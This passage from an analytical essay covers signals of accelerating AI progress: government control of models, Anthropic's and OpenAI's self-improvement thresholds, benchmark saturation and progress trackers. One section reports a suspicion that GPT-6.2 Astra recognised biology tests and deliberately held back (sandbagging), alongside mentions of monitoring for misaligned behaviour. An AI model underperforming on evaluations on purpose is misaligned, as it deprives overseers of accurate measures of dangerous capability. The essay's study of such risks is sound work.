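| Use of the US–China incident channel | Agreed in September 2026, triggers undefined in mid-November | Quick answers: agreed pacing becomes more realistic | Each use also means that something has gone wrong |

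State control is probably the most important of these signs, and one of the hardest to interpret. When OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6, only users the White House had approved could get access (thezvi, *GPT-5.6*). That could be the start of a government keeping the best AI for itself, or a sensible precaution with a model that is good at hacking. Officials' use of the computing power would be a clearer sign. If Washington or Beijing merged rival projects and gave them more chips, it would be racing, but if it took control and opened the sites to foreign inspectors, it would be preparing to slow down.

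The kind of protection also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described encrypted model weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. A company would want these in any scenario, to stop criminals and contain its own agents. Anti-aircraft missiles around a data centre would be much stronger evidence, because they make sense only if somebody expects an attack. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, data centres stay unfortified so that rivals can still threaten them. A country that fortified its largest sites would undermine that arrangement, whatever its motive.

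Theft reports and the Chinese lag are easier to interpret together. If the lag suddenly fell from six months to one without a visible increase in Chinese computing power, theft or very successful distillation would be a likely cause, even if no company had reported a break-in. A steady fall over a year would fit better with Chinese researchers finding their own improvements or with American companies slowing down.

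A lack of reported use of the incident channel could mean that no incidents have happened, that neither government trusts the channel, or that both are using it in secret. Regular public rehearsals would be a better sign that the governments intend to use it. Rehearsals are inexpensive, but a government that planned to ignore the channel in a crisis would have less reason to staff it and practise.

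### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold for automated AI research. Its models would cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic sees, or expects, capabilities improving at least twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. The pace must also be at least double the fastest it sustained, over three or more generations of models, before AI helped much.
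2. Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each contributed a threefold gain a year, effective compute grew ninefold a year, and a company doubling that pace would need an 81-fold gain in a year.

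Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, admitting that it had been hard to define. The July version explicitly excludes the case where AI is dramatically speeding up research, but only enough to keep overall progress steady as other sources of progress fade.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the AI self-improvement threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company said it had not found any current model to be over the threshold and was still evaluating the data. It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised past accelerations immediately and might miss one in future.

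Cotra's reading is plausible but hard to confirm. METR's central figure was 1.9, just under the required 2, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison also has to be with Anthropic's fastest earlier period, but METR compared recent progress with an average and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained period was 20 per cent above that average, the figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. However, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and METR thought further acceleration was a significant risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised, in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

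Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to disclose more, but would not automatically make it stop. If a risk report left out information that outside researchers would need to judge the danger, Anthropic would have to give the full version to at least one external reviewer with no financial stake in the company. The reviewer would publish an assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, have AI search them for threats, and fund ambitious security research, but it describes such plans as goals that it will grade itself on.

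Anthropic's firmest promise to slow down applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The company must then delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. With OpenAI so close behind, that condition would be hard to meet. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them can make a strong safety case. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop on its own because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

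### OpenAI's rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models for AI self-improvement and other dangers, and a rating of High or Critical triggers safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its rules, High for self-improvement meant roughly that AI helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical, a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling, meant either fully automated AI research or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

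OpenAI reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached a High rating for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, was the company's first public model with that rating. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold.

OpenAI based the rating partly on tests of research skills, such as finding out why a real experiment had failed. In one test, Astra cut the time to train a small language model by about 43 per cent, and Sol by 15 per cent, therandomarchivist reported. Yet thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. Someone who watched only the index would have missed the difference that put Astra over the threshold.

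OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from deploying a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders decide whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees the decision. For Astra, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of internal training and tests. thezvi doubts these measures would be enough if they were needed.

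These thresholds have sometimes changed what a company does. In August, OpenAI slowed model development after early tests suggested that Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the Hugging Face attack and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research as reasons. But the same company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides how much protection is enough, so outsiders would find it hard to detect a missed or postponed rating.

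### How indicators fail

Once models have mastered a benchmark, researchers switch to a harder one, and the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Nor can anyone project how future models will score on tests that do not exist yet. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* With so little room left for improvement, that tier can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or stopping.

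A model can also do worse on tests on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Its scores on some biology tests fell slightly, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that Astra noticed the tests and held back. Ordinary differences between the tests could also explain the gap, but a flat score on a dangerous skill is now weaker evidence that the skill has not improved.

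Self-reports have the opposite problem, because people can overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, broad answer categories and framing. Executives' statements are even weaker evidence. According to therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. A company would have reason to say this during a boom even if its research had not sped up much.

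Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check the report's conclusions. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker reason to hide results. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and noted that OpenAI had published monthly success rates on real research tasks. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report, which would inform lawmakers without revealing its contents to competitors.

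Secrecy is also likely to grow as the stakes rise. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, partly because some information has become very sensitive. A government project would probably restrict access much further.

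It can also be informative when a company stops publishing its research figures. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of this is 60 per cent in the fast scenario and 20 per cent in the others. If the company stopped, the observer should raise the chance of fast progress from 40 to 67 per cent. The observer can infer this only if the company had been publishing regularly, which is a good reason to demand regular figures while publishing them is still fairly harmless.

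### Who is keeping track

The appliedAI Institute's 36-month outlook, last updated on August 6, uses AI to monitor news and other signals, and human experts review the results. It matches 33 policy measures to three speeds of AI progress. Twenty are worth taking at any speed, eight make sense unless progress plateaus, and five are only for accelerated progress.

One of those five is a mechanism for responding quickly to unexpected jumps in capability. Governments would need to build it before they knew that progress had accelerated, so waiting for clear signs makes little sense. The outlook also leaves political choices out of its scenario definitions, so a deliberate pause could look like a plateau.

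The AI Futures Project compares events with the dated predictions in *AI 2027*. AI Digest runs a yearly survey of forecasts, and anyone can check those for 2026 after the year ends. Its 2025 survey shows why a tracker should keep different measures separate. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Averaging the overestimate and the underestimate might have suggested that the forecasts were about right.

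The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, began as a yearly publication in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to add interim updates within the year. Such broad international reviews carry authority with governments, but they will probably be too slow to warn of changes that happen within weeks.

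Anthropic wants other companies to publish measures of automation like its own. Comparable monthly figures would help a lot, but the companies have no standard way to measure automation, and they increasingly use AI to judge AI's work. Outside auditors could check a sample of the tasks by hand.

These trackers cover technical progress much better than relations between governments. Washington and Beijing could publish how many export licences they grant, how often they rehearse the incident channel and how quickly the other side answers. These figures would not reveal how to build better AI. Thefts are harder to disclose, because a government that announces one may also reveal how it found out.
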